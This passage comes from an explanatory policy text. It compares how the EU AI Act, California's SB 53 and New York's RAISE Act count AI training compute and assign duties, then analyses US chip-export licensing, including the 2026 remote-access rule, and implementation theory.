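The Commission's 30% margin of error makes no difference to Alder in Europe, where its model is ten times over the threshold. In California, the same margin would matter more than anything in the table, since the true total could be anywhere from about 7.4 to 13.7 × 10^25. The American definitions don't provide for any margin.

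Someone who wants to prevent a catastrophe has good reason to count the compute used to generate synthetic data, because that data helps make the model more capable. They also have good reason to object to the exemption for public data. If California adopted that exemption, Alder could publish its synthetic data and drop below the threshold without changing the model. The same person might want to count the training of any larger model that Alder distilled, because the smaller model inherits some of its abilities.

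A defender of small firms would prefer a shorter list, ideally one that doesn't require records of discarded text. Someone trying to slow AI development might want to include failed experiments, because they help researchers find more efficient methods. People who want public information have less at stake in which rule regulators choose, as long as every company uses the same one.

The Commission counts training compute in two ways. The AI Act places a lighter set of duties, mostly about documentation and copyright, on all general-purpose models. The Commission generally includes a model in this group if training it took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. For models that stay below 10^25 FLOP, a company counts only the compute that directly changes the model's parameters. The compute used to generate private synthetic data therefore counts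 towards the 10^25 threshold but not the 10^23 one.

### Later changes to the same model

In all three places, the count continues after the first training run. The Commission treats everything a company does to its model after pre-training starts, even after release, as part of the same model's life, so Alder couldn't reset the total by giving an update a new name. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's guide, points out that later training could push a model over New York's threshold even if pre-training didn't. If Alder had used no synthetic data and released its model at 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP, another 0.6 × 10^25 of fine-tuning would have pushed it over.

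This suits the safety regulator, who cares what the finished model can do, but is less welcome to a company that wants to know its duties before it starts. SB 53 leaves companies some discretion because it doesn't define a "material" modification. Each large developer also explains in its own safety framework how it decides when a model has changed enough to require new disclosures.

A running total still misses some improvements. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) looked for gaps in the AI Act and in Biden's order, which was then in force. They found that the order didn't settle whether fine-tuning counted, and that neither rule dealt fully with models built from earlier ones or with the compute used to run a model. A developer could therefore end up with a more capable model that the law treated like a weaker one.

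Pistillo and Villalobos propose including fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, since they find a statistically significant gain in performance at about that point. SB 53 and RAISE have since gone further by including all fine-tuning. For models that reuse earlier ones, Pistillo and Villalobos would adjust the total by a factor of up to about ten to reflect the compute the developer saved. They would also have regulators take inference compute into account.

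The safety regulator would welcome these adjustments, but they would make the total depend on judgement. Suppose a developer builds on an earlier model and uses 2 × 10^25 FLOP. If reuse cut the compute it needed by a factor of ten, its adjusted total is 2 × 10^26, which is above the American threshold. If the factor was three, the total is 6 × 10^25, which is below it. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that current estimates of these savings come from experiments designed for other purposes. An unadjusted count has more gaps, but companies and regulators would have less to argue about.

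The $5 million test for distilled models in the earlier version of RAISE would have been simpler to apply. Dropping it helped smaller developers but excluded from RAISE the cheap copies that most worry the safety regulator.

### Who is responsible for a modified model?

Suppose another company, Birch, obtains Alder's model and trains it further with 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The Commission would treat Birch as the "provider" of the modified model, the company with the legal duties, only if Birch used more than a third of the original model's training compute. The original took 10.5 × 10^25 FLOP, so the threshold is 3.5 × 10^25 and Birch isn't the provider. If Birch had used 4 × 10^25, it would have had to notify the Commission and take on the EU's duties for the most advanced models.

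The answer changes if Birch can't find out or estimate how much compute Alder used. The Commission then uses a third of the EU's threshold instead, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Birch has used six times that much, so it becomes the provider. Birch could therefore have duties that it would have avoided if Alder had published the figure.

The Commission chose a relative test because training on the same amount of new data takes more compute if the model is larger. An earlier draft had a fixed test, under which a company would have become a provider if it used more than about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines*. Birch exceeded that amount thousands of times over. The draft also set the threshold for general-purpose models at 10^22 FLOP, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes. The Commission raised this to 10^23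 after deciding that its smaller example models, trained for research by academics and other non-commercial groups, weren't typical of those the Act should cover.

Both changes favour small firms and researchers. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission says that companies that modify models become providers only in exceptional circumstances. The safety regulator might find this too generous. By the estimate reported earlier, fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute. For Alder's model, 1% is about 10^24 FLOP, which is too little to meet even the fallback test, so Birch could make the model more dangerous without becoming responsible for it. The Commission's reasoning suggests that Alder should anticipate such changes in its own risk assessment, because the Commission shifts responsibility to Birch only for changes too large for Alder to foresee.

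Counting synthetic data makes the threshold stricter for Alder but the one-third modification test looser for Birch. A third of Alder's total is about 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP without the synthetic data and 3.5 × 10^25 with it. If Birch used 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, it would be responsible under the narrower count but not the broader one. Even the safety regulator, then, might not want the broadest count everywhere.

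SB 53 and RAISE have no such test. Birch's modification brings the model's total to 12.5 × 10^25 FLOP, so it is a frontier model. But both acts define a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power on the model to meet the threshold. Birch has used only a fifth of the threshold, so it seems to have no duties. A state might reply that Alder's original training run counts towards Birch's total, because the definition of a frontier model includes it. If Alder had stopped at 9 × 10^25 FLOP before Birch added its 2 × 10^25, counting only each developer's own compute would leave a frontier model with no frontier developer.

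The vetoed SB 1047 would have avoided this uncertainty by setting a second threshold, for fine-tuning. According to the California State Assembly, a company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations would have created a separate covered model. Birch would have been below that threshold too, but it would have known whether its model counted as a separate covered model.

### When is notice due, and who sees it?

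In the EU, Alder has to estimate its total compute before pre-training begins. If it expects to exceed 10^25 FLOP, it must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving its estimate to two significant figures and explaining its method. If it expects to stay below, it must keep monitoring its compute in case its plans change. The Commission keeps company secrets in these files confidential.

In California and New York, Alder becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a model and intends to use enough compute to cross the threshold. If its annual revenue is above $500 million, it must also publish a safety framework. Neither SB 53 nor RAISE requires a notice that a particular model has crossed the threshold. When Alder releases the model, it must publish a report giving the model's release date, languages and intended uses, and large developers must add a summary of their risk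 assessments. The report doesn't have to state how much compute Alder used. In Europe, officials see the compute figure before the model exists.

Large developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. New York requires similar summaries and a form of registration. According to *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, by Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a large developer can't develop or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. The statement names the company's main owners and contacts, which helps officials find the developer, but it doesn't include the size of its models. The state publishes a list of the companies that have filed one.

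Before publishing documents under either act, companies can remove trade secrets and details that might threaten cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. The public can't use records requests to obtain incident reports or the summaries about internal use, although officials may share them with other parts of government. California will publish anonymised information about incidents each year from 2027, and New York from 2028.

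Early, private notice is most useful to people who want to prevent a catastrophe or slow development, because it gives them time to act before anyone can copy the model. It also suits people who worry about rival states, since a public notice could reveal what a company is planning. Public reports serve citizens and journalists better, but they arrive only at release. In the earlier example, C and D both support reporting, but C, who worries about dangerous models, would probably prefer the European arrangement, while D, who cares about citizens' right to know, would probably prefer the American one.

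### Can a company dispute the result?

The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP matches the capabilities of the most advanced models. Alder can try to rebut this presumption with test results or forecasts, but it has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It can't argue that its safeguards have removed the risk, because the Commission regards safeguards as part of managing a risky model, not as a reason to exempt it. The Commission also considers how far a model is above the threshold, so Alder, at ten times the threshold, would have a harder case than a company that had barely crossed it.

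The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. In principle this should please both the safety regulator, who can ask the Commission to add a dangerous small model, and the small-business regulator, who can hope that it will exempt a harmless large one. But each decision takes staff time, and there may be many. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably exceed 10^25 FLOP in the following months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it hadn't committed to doing so.

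California and New York don't let companies rebut a model's classification as a frontier model or let officials add a smaller model to the category. A dangerous model trained with 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP is therefore not a frontier model, even though a harmless one trained with 10.5 × 10^25 is. This suits companies that want predictable rules and people who want information about the largest models, whether or not those models are dangerous.

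A fixed result makes the definition more important. California must review its definition by January 2027, and the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists what the reviewers must consider. They should favour a simple test that developers can apply before training and outsiders can verify. A test that counted private synthetic data would do badly on all three criteria. A developer may not know in advance how much data it will generate and would have to keep records of text it threw away, which nobody outside the company could easily check.

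### Who should supply the figures?

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that the EU, Biden's order and the UK's voluntary scheme relied on companies to report their own compute. None had an independent technical way to check that the figures were accurate or that companies had disclosed every training run they should have. SB 53 and RAISE, which the paper doesn't examine, also leave developers to count their own compute. Both laws forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but that ban may not cover a mistaken count that the developer never has to publish.

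Cloud companies could provide a second set of figures. They already record the number and type of chips each customer rents, and for how long, for billing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates using these records as possible today. Software can also help identify what customers are doing. In one set of tests, it recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, although researchers haven't systematically tested it against customers who try to disguise their work.

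Cloud companies' records measure something different from the legal total. Suppose Alder rented all its chips and spent another 3 × 10^25 FLOP on failed experiments and safety tests. Its cloud company's records would show about 13.5 × 10^25 FLOP, but the Commission's count would still be 10.5 × 10^25. The cloud company might also be unable to tell synthetic data generation from ordinary use, since both involve a finished model generating text. If Alder instead did its pre-training in its own data centre and rented chips only for reinforcement learning, the cloud company would see just 1.5 × 10^25. If a customer used several cloud companies, its compute use would be hard to track unless those companies shared records.

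A regulator who wants to prevent a catastrophe needs the developer's report to learn what a model can do, and could use cloud records to check whether the report is plausible. She would want both kept private, since they could help a thief find a valuable model. Those who want to deny capability to rivals learn more from the cloud company, which can find out who its customers are as well as how much compute they use. Someone trying to slow development might also prefer cloud records, because they include the experiments that the Commission's count leaves out.

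Replacing developers' reports with cloud records would hurt people who want public information, because cloud records are full of customers' secrets and would almost certainly stay confidential. A start-up would have less paperwork if its cloud company did the reporting, but some cloud companies also build AI models, and the start-up may not want a competitor studying how it uses its chips.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal that would limit this intrusion. Cloud companies would add up each customer's chip-hours, without looking at the customer's data or code, and issue a warning when the total reached a set fraction of a legal threshold. Alder would trigger a warning set at half of 10^26 FLOP well before it finished pre-training, so officials would have time to ask how it planned to count the rest.

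## Can one chip-export licence serve security, trade and revenue?

Most duties triggered by a training-compute threshold are reporting duties, and developers supply the figures themselves. An export licence gives officials more control because they can refuse it. The United States has required licences for advanced AI chips bound for China since October 2022. Presidents Biden and Trump both kept the requirement, but their officials have used or tried to use it to hold China back, reward countries for good security, raise money and attract investment.

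### Denial, with a gap

The Biden administration imposed the first controls on 7 October 2022. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Comments to BIS on October 2022 IFR* (2023) describes them as limits on China's development and production of certain chips and chipmaking equipment. The controls were meant to deny China these capabilities. The licence requirement suited that purpose because it covered the whole of China, so officials didn't have to show that a particular buyer worked for the army.

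The Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports for the Commerce Department, amended the controls a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The amended rule kept the China-wide requirement, as a summary in the National Law Review (2023) explains, and extended the controls to chips sent to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. A Chinese company could no longer avoid the controls by buying chips for its own data centre in Malaysia, but the rule didn't clearly stop it from renting time on chips in someone else's. The bureau left that question open when it later corrected the rule, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Corrections Rule*.

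According to an article in the National Law Review (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon became some of the largest importers of advanced American AI chips, while demand in China plummeted. Smugglers probably took some of those chips to China, but data centres could also rent them to Chinese companies without moving them.

### Chips in return for safeguards

In January 2025, days before Biden left office, the bureau published the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required licences worldwide, sorted countries into tiers and controlled exports of some advanced models' parameters. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI* describes the rule as aiming to keep advanced AI from malicious actors and to give countries and companies access to large clusters if they accepted certain security measures.

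The second aim was bargaining power. A government that wanted many chips would have had to offer better security in return. The rule also made a concession to trade by letting each customer receive about 1,700 advanced chips a year without a licence.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) recounts that chip companies and US allies protested against the Diffusion Rule's worldwide licensing. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule and would write a replacement, but the older licence requirements for China remained.

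### A share of the sales

President Trump announced in August 2025 that Nvidia and AMD would pay the government 15% of their revenue from selling certain less advanced chips to China. In December he said he would allow sales of a more powerful chip, Nvidia's H200, in return for 25%.

A month later the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made such sales easier to approve. Officials had previously refused licences for chips like the H200 by default. They would now consider each application on its merits if the exporter met certain conditions. The bureau justified the change as necessary to maintain American technological superiority and didn't mention a share of revenue.

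The rule sorts chips partly by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 can perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. The H200's is 15,832. Case-by-case review is available only for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory speed. AMD's MI325X just qualifies with a TPP of 20,919, but Nvidia's newer B200 exceeds the limit at 36,000.

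That ceiling serves the goal of denial by keeping the best chips out of China. Two other conditions protect American buyers. An exporter must certify that its sales to China won't delay any American order, and it can't ship more than half as many units of a chip to China and Macau as it has shipped to customers in the United States. The exporter must also tell officials which customers in China and certain other countries would use the chips remotely.

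An independent American laboratory must check each shipment, or a sample from it, before the chips leave the country. The check helps officials confirm that the chips are as slow as the exporter claims. It also requires chips made in Taiwan to pass through the United States, which could make it easier to collect a payment on them.

The goals of raising revenue and denying China chips conflict most directly here. Suppose Nvidia has shipped 200,000 H200s to American customers and may therefore send up to 100,000 to China. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, those chips would sell for $3 billion, and a 25% share would give the government $750 million. Refusing half the licences on security grounds would cost the government $375 million, and keeping all the chips out of China would cost it the full $750 million.

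The volume limit doesn't settle this conflict, because if American orders double, the number of chips that may go to China doubles too. That may satisfy someone who wants the United States to stay ahead, but someone who thinks these chips will help the Chinese military has reason to object to every additional shipment.

Supporters of the sales could reply that selling H200s to China is good for security, because it might keep China dependent on foreign chips and take customers away from Chinese chipmakers. If so, a licence could serve both purposes. But if China uses the H200s to train better models and develops its own chips just as quickly, the government will have earned money by weakening its own controls. Part of this dispute is about the effects of the sales, so evidence about Chinese chip production could narrow it.

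### Investment as the price

In late February 2026 the Commerce Department sent other agencies a draft rule under which it would have asked some chip buyers for investment. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* describes requirements that increased with the size of the planned cluster. Orders of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would have received quick approval. Buyers of medium-sized clusters would have had to disclose their business activities and accept inspections by American officials. Buyers seeking 200,000 or more chips in one country would probably have had to negotiate with the US government, obtain security assurances from their own government and invest in AI infrastructure in the United States.

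The department was considering turning its approach to the Gulf into a general policy. Licences for sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates reportedly required a dollar of investment in American AI infrastructure for every dollar spent in those countries. On those terms, a company planning a $10 billion data centre outside the United States would need another $10 billion to invest in American infrastructure.

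Fast approval for small orders would have helped chipmakers keep foreign customers, and inspections would have helped officials look for smuggling. The investment condition had little to do with either goal. It would have worked only if buyers wanted American chips enough to invest as well as pay for the chips. Anyone who wanted American chips to become the world's standard had reason to worry that some buyers would choose other suppliers.

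The draft disappeared from the government's list of pending rules in March. An American official told Reuters that it had never got beyond an early stage. Tom's Hardware wrote that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement within the administration about security and market share.

### Closing the rental gap

The next rule gave priority to denying access. The Bureau of Industry and Security released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. Its stated purpose is to stop certain foreign actors from using American computing technology to threaten US security, for example by developing weapons of mass destruction, conducting cyber-espionage or spreading disinformation. The rule also formally removes the Diffusion Rule from the regulations.

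The bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), combines this purpose with a commitment to the worldwide adoption of American technology. It describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, although the bureau is part of the Commerce Department. The law firm WilmerHale suggests in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that this wording reflects a split between agencies over whether to issue the rule at all.

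The timing also suggests political pressure. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned days earlier amid a scandal involving Megaspeed, a cloud company accused of diverting Nvidia chips to China. He soon got his job back. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* quotes Rush Doshi, a former Biden official, who thinks the controversy drove the rule.

Under the new data-centre control, a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a foreign data centre that gives certain companies access to more than 12 million TPP. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. There are 22 such countries, including China, Russia and Iran.

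An H100 has the same TPP as an H200, about 15,800, so the limit is equivalent to:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The more precise figure of 15,832 gives 758. Faster chips use up the allowance sooner, as figures from the National Law Review show.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
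| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

We can compare a limit on chips with a limit on training if we assume how long the chips run. Dividing 12 million by 16 bits gives 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second. At half that speed, a company would need about ten months to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and about eight and a half years to reach California's 10^26. The limit is therefore far below what a company needs to train a leading model, which suits someone who wants denial. The limit also restricts companies that only want to run models for many customers.

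The Diffusion Rule's licence-free allowance was more than twice as large, at 26.9 million TPP, and the withdrawn draft would have given quick approval to orders of about 54 million TPP. But those figures applied to buyers in general, while the new limit applies only to computing power that reaches the listed companies.

### Who has to ask whom?

A Chinese company can't avoid the control by renting chips through a subsidiary in Singapore, because the control also applies to subsidiaries of companies headquartered in China. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that it also covers a customer from elsewhere who rents the chips to train models for a Chinese company.

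Splitting the work between data centres may not help either. The limit applies to sites that pool their resources together, even if they are linked only digitally. Training one model across several sites would usually link them. A company could more plausibly run separate copies of a finished model in unconnected data centres, each below the limit.

To apply the control, a chip supplier has to know who its customer's customers are. If it sells servers to a data centre in Malaysia, the bureau expects it to obtain the results of the data centre's know-your-customer checks, including whether Chinese owners control any of the tenants. If the data centre can't or won't answer, the bureau presumes that the supplier knows about a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing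 Power* (2026) adds that suppliers who don't need a licence must warn buyers that the buyers may need one later if they start providing that much computing power to the listed companies.

Data centres that were already providing this much access have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Otherwise they may "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale notes that the rule doesn't identify which existing prohibition the licence would exempt them from. The threat of restrictions could still work, because a data centre that loses access to new American chips will have trouble keeping up with its competitors.

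The bureau also claims that part of this activity has been illegal since 2023. In its view, a data centre's chips were already "for" a Chinese company if that company used more than half of the centre's computing power. A data centre that has 500 H100s and rents 400 of them to a Chinese company is below the new limit of 758, but would have needed a licence under the old rule on the bureau's reading. The bureau advises violators to report themselves, but WilmerHale points out that the bureau had previously advised that providing computing power as a service wasn't subject to export controls.

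Two gaps in the new control help trade. Data centres don't need a licence to provide computing power solely for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos a user sees, though suppliers must report such arrangements. The control also doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company could rent a large cluster in Virginia, and the rent might go to an American owner. Whether or not the drafters intended it, this second gap serves American revenue better than it serves the aim of denying China computing power.

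### Five countries and an American exemption

The rule requires a second licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. The bureau considers the risk of diversion too high in these countries. Holland & Knight describes a separate requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies.

In the five countries, a buyer with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States is exempt from the licence requirement if the supplier reports the shipment each month. The reports help officials find missing chips. But the exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage, since they can fill a data centre in Malaysia without waiting for the licence that a Malaysian competitor needs. The data-centre control still applies to them, so the exemption doesn't let them rent large clusters to Chinese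 companies.

The bureau threatens countries that tolerate evasion with new licence requirements, a lower status in the export-control system, or import restrictions, which would affect trade in other goods. The government would use this bargaining power to get help with enforcement, whereas the withdrawn draft would have used it to get investment.

### What does case-by-case review decide?

Officials will consider applications under the new rule case by case. According to the newsletter ChinaTalk, the rule doesn't state what factors they will consider, which seems to be true of the data-centre licences. But for the five-country licences, a second summary in the National Law Review (2026) lists three factors: the effect on American security and foreign policy, the quality of the country's own export controls, and its cooperation with the bureau on enforcement. The last two reward governments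 that help with denial, but "foreign policy" could cover almost anything, including a trade deal.

Of the two officials imagined earlier, A wants a licence to restrict exports and B wants it to expand them, yet both could support the data-centre control. ChinaTalk reports that the bureau expects about 100 more applications a year. A might expect the bureau to refuse 90 of them, and B might expect it to approve 90. A presumption of denial would have lost B's support, and a promise to approve any application with good customer checks might have lost A's. This part of their agreement is spurious because the control omits the criteria for deciding applications, which lets each official keep hoping for a different result.

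Officials who agree on a licensing rule but not on its purpose will have the same argument over each application. For example, a Malaysian data centre with good records and a large Chinese tenant may apply. One official sees a rival gaining computing power, while another sees a customer for American chips. The rule doesn't specify which matters more, so the licensing officer's decision may depend on who has the most influence with the Commerce Secretary that week. A data centre that can't predict the decision may turn away the tenant or buy fewer chips.

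There is a case for letting officials use discretion, because they don't yet know how data centres will respond and evaders could design around rigid criteria. Reviewing individual applications also lets officials distinguish a tenant that runs shopping recommendations from one that designs missiles. But they could publish the factors they consider without promising a result, as the bureau did for the five countries. The January rule goes further by making exporters meet specific conditions before officials will consider an application on its merits.

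An official can also avoid deciding. ChinaTalk reports that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, applied to put 1.12 million H200 chips in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and that the bureau returned all the applications without action. While this lasts, supporters of denial get the same result as a refusal, and supporters of sales can still hope for approval. Neither side learns what the policy is, and the government earns nothing from the chips.

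The January rule kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' data centres outside China. A Chinese company therefore had a better chance of getting H200s in Shanghai than in Malaysia. This is strange if the only purpose is to keep computing power from Chinese companies, and it suggests that licensing policy had become a collection of separate compromises.

### How much could the rule deny?

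ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips abroad provide about a fifth of China's AI computing power and about a third (roughly 1.2 million H100s) of what it can use to train the most advanced models. ChinaTalk calls these numbers illustrative, and they are considerably uncertain. Its April estimate, made before it built a new model, put the rented share of the total at more than a third.

One way to measure the rule's effect is how much later Chinese companies would reach a given amount of computing power. According to one estimate, each additional 10 percentage points of rented computing that the rule stops would set China back a little over a month by the end of 2028. The share it stops depends on what the rule covers, how many licences officials approve and how much computing leaks through.

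The rule's effect depends heavily on how much officials approve, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose the rule covers 95% of rented computing, and customers still obtain 30% of what officials refuse. If officials refuse half of the computing covered, the rule stops 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.7 ≈ 33% of rented computing, which causes a delay of between three and four months. If they refuse a tenth, it stops about 7%, and the delay is less than a month. The same text could therefore satisfy A or B, because it leaves the approval decisions to others.

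The exception for recommender systems could matter nearly as much. ChinaTalk reports that DayOne, which runs two of the largest data centres in the Malaysian state of Johor, gets 69% of its revenue from a company with a leading short-video platform, probably ByteDance. The exception covers recommending videos but not generating them, and the same chips can do both, so the bureau has to work out what DayOne's tenants are using them for.

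ChinaTalk's estimates cover computing power, not model quality, and Chinese developers might offset some of the loss by distilling American models or using their chips more efficiently. ChinaTalk also considers it uncertain whether Commerce will enforce the rule, because Trump pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Huang a week after the rule's release. Some companies have already cut back their dealings with Chinese customers, however. Oracle cancelled a reported lease of 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent in early November, before the rule appeared, after American officials expressed concern. The Financial Times reported that the chipmakers TSMC and Samsung had begun pausing shipments to some Chinese customers because another part of the rule makes it harder for Chinese designers to have advanced chips made abroad.

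### Responses from Asia

China's government objected to the purpose and the method. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that the Foreign Ministry complained that Washington was interfering in China's trade with other countries. The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Both ministries accused the United States of departing from understandings between the two governments, whose leaders were about to meet in Shenzhen.

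The countries that host the data centres have other purposes. Singapore wants to protect its reputation and its supply of chips. Its ministries say they don't condone companies using Singapore to evade other countries' export controls, but they are also exploring "trusted access" for Singaporean companies (The Business Times, *Singapore to ‘carefully’ study new US advanced semiconductor export controls*). Host countries can help deny chips to others in the hope of getting more themselves.

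Malaysia has more to lose. The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* reports that data-centre and cloud projects made up more than a third of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. In the bank CIMB's worst case, the restrictions would cause six months of disruption, postpone a quarter of current construction and reduce Malaysia's economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points.

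Malaysian ministers first asked Washington to explain the rule and planned to notify 117 approved data-centre projects of the requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). On 25 November the second finance minister promised that Malaysia would comply. But on 1 December, The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted the rule for American companies and rejected limits on investors from elsewhere. The five-country licence mostly spares American companies, so Anwar's position would leave out many of the companies that the rule is meant to control.

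Even a government willing to help enforce chip-export curbs may lack the information to do so. Malaysia's trade minister told parliament that officials didn't know who was importing the chips and had asked the United States for a list, as The Business Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs* reports. Washington receives the monthly reports on American buyers. Sharing them could improve enforcement, though the buyers might not want a foreign government to see their orders.

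### What Congress could settle

Denying chips to China has support from both parties in Congress. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the November rule. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, accused the Commerce Department of doing too little to keep chips from China, according to a Reuters report relayed in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. A proposed amendment that the House Rules Committee (2026) published in June describes chip controls as a bipartisan priority across several administrations.

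The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, by an overwhelming majority according to *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* (Li, 2026). The bill would let the government restrict remote access to American technology through cloud services. It hadn't become law when the bureau issued the November rule, and it will lapse in early January 2027 if this Congress doesn't pass it.

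That leaves the rule open to a legal challenge. The bureau lobbied for the bill, apparently because it thought it needed new authority, and then acted without the bill. A data centre in Malaysia could argue that a law about exporting goods doesn't cover renting out computing power. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies may also want to contest the 12 million limit and the way the bureau adds up linked sites, on which it is accepting comments until 19 January.

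A new law could answer the first objection by granting the authority. It would do little to resolve the conflict between denying exports and selling chips unless Congress also told officials what to weigh when they review an application. Members who want to block China and members who want American companies to keep their foreign customers can agree more easily on granting the authority than on those instructions.

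## Who decides what a rule is for once it is in force?

If Congress gave the Commerce Department authority over rented chips without saying what to weigh, licensing officers would have to decide. Sunstein noticed that when legislators give a regulatory agency a vague instruction, the job of making it specific is "left to people who were not parties to the agreement".

The officials who apply a rule may have aims that no legislator voted for, such as clearing a backlog or avoiding a quarrel with another agency. They may also prefer one of the legislators' purposes to the others. Courts can correct them, but neither the officials nor the judges were parties to the legislators' agreement.

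### Seventy approvals

In *Implementation* (1973), the political scientists Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky studied a programme that almost everyone supported. In 1966 a federal agency promised about $23 million for public works in Oakland, California, hoping to create around 3,000 jobs for unemployed residents, especially those from minority groups. Three years later the agency had spent only a small part of the money and created few jobs.

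Nobody had set out to wreck the programme. The participants agreed that Oakland needed jobs, but some had more urgent work, some disagreed about who should be in charge, and some had to follow procedures that didn't fit together. Pressman and Wildavsky counted 70 separate approvals, which they called clearances, that the programme needed along the way. If each had a 99% chance of success, the chance of getting all of them would be:

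0.99^70 ≈ 0.49

So the programme would fail slightly more often than not, even with almost complete goodwill at every step. If each approval had a 95% chance, the programme would get all 70 only about 3% of the time.

The calculation assumes that the approvals are independent of one another, which is rarely true. Suppose the 70 approvals come from ten offices, and each office decides once, with a 99% chance of approving all its requests. The chance of success is then 0.99^10, or about 90%. People can also ask again after a refusal. If every refused request gets one more try with the same 99% chance, each approval has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, and all 70 succeed 99.3% of the time. The political scientist Elinor Bowen made this kind of objection in 1982.

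Conflicting purposes can make the share of sales approved lower than the formula suggests. Imagine that a chip sale needs approval from two offices. One approves only sales too small to help a foreign army, and the other approves only sales large enough to matter to American chipmakers. Each approves half of all applications. If their decisions were independent, a quarter of the sales would go through. But the two offices never approve the same sale, so none go through, even though both offices may have supported the licensing rule when the government adopted it.

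### Ambiguity and conflict

Some compute rules need hardly any approvals. For example, a developer that expects to exceed the EU's threshold only has to file a notice. Richard Matland's *Synthesizing the Implementation Literature* (1995) is more useful for comparing such different rules, because it classifies policies by how vague they are and how much the people carrying them out disagree. Matland argued that the two together determine what matters most in practice. The table adds a compute rule to each of Matland's four types, though these placements are inferences.

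| The policy | What mostly decides the outcome | Matland's example | A compute rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, with little conflict | Money and staff | Eradicating smallpox | Notifying the Commission of a model above 10^25 FLOP |
| Clear, with much conflict | Power to compel or bargain | Busing pupils to desegregate schools | The US limit of 12 million TPP for some foreign customers |
| Vague, with little conflict | Who takes part locally and what they know | Head Start, a programme for young children | Deciding which changes to a model are "material" under SB 53 |
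| Vague, with much conflict | The strongest local coalition | Community action agencies in the 1960s war on poverty | Chip licences that officials review case by case without stated criteria |

Matland also noticed that vagueness tends to reduce conflict while a bill is in the legislature, since each side can read its own purpose into the words. It is therefore hard to tell whether a policy is in the low-conflict rows because nobody objects to its effects or because nobody knows them yet. SB 53's phrase "material modifications" seems to cause little conflict now, but that could change when a company at 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP has to decide whether its latest round of fine-tuning counts.

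A vague rule that caused little conflict can therefore cause much more once an official writes a definition that makes it clear. The losing side may then go to court.

### Reading a law by its purpose

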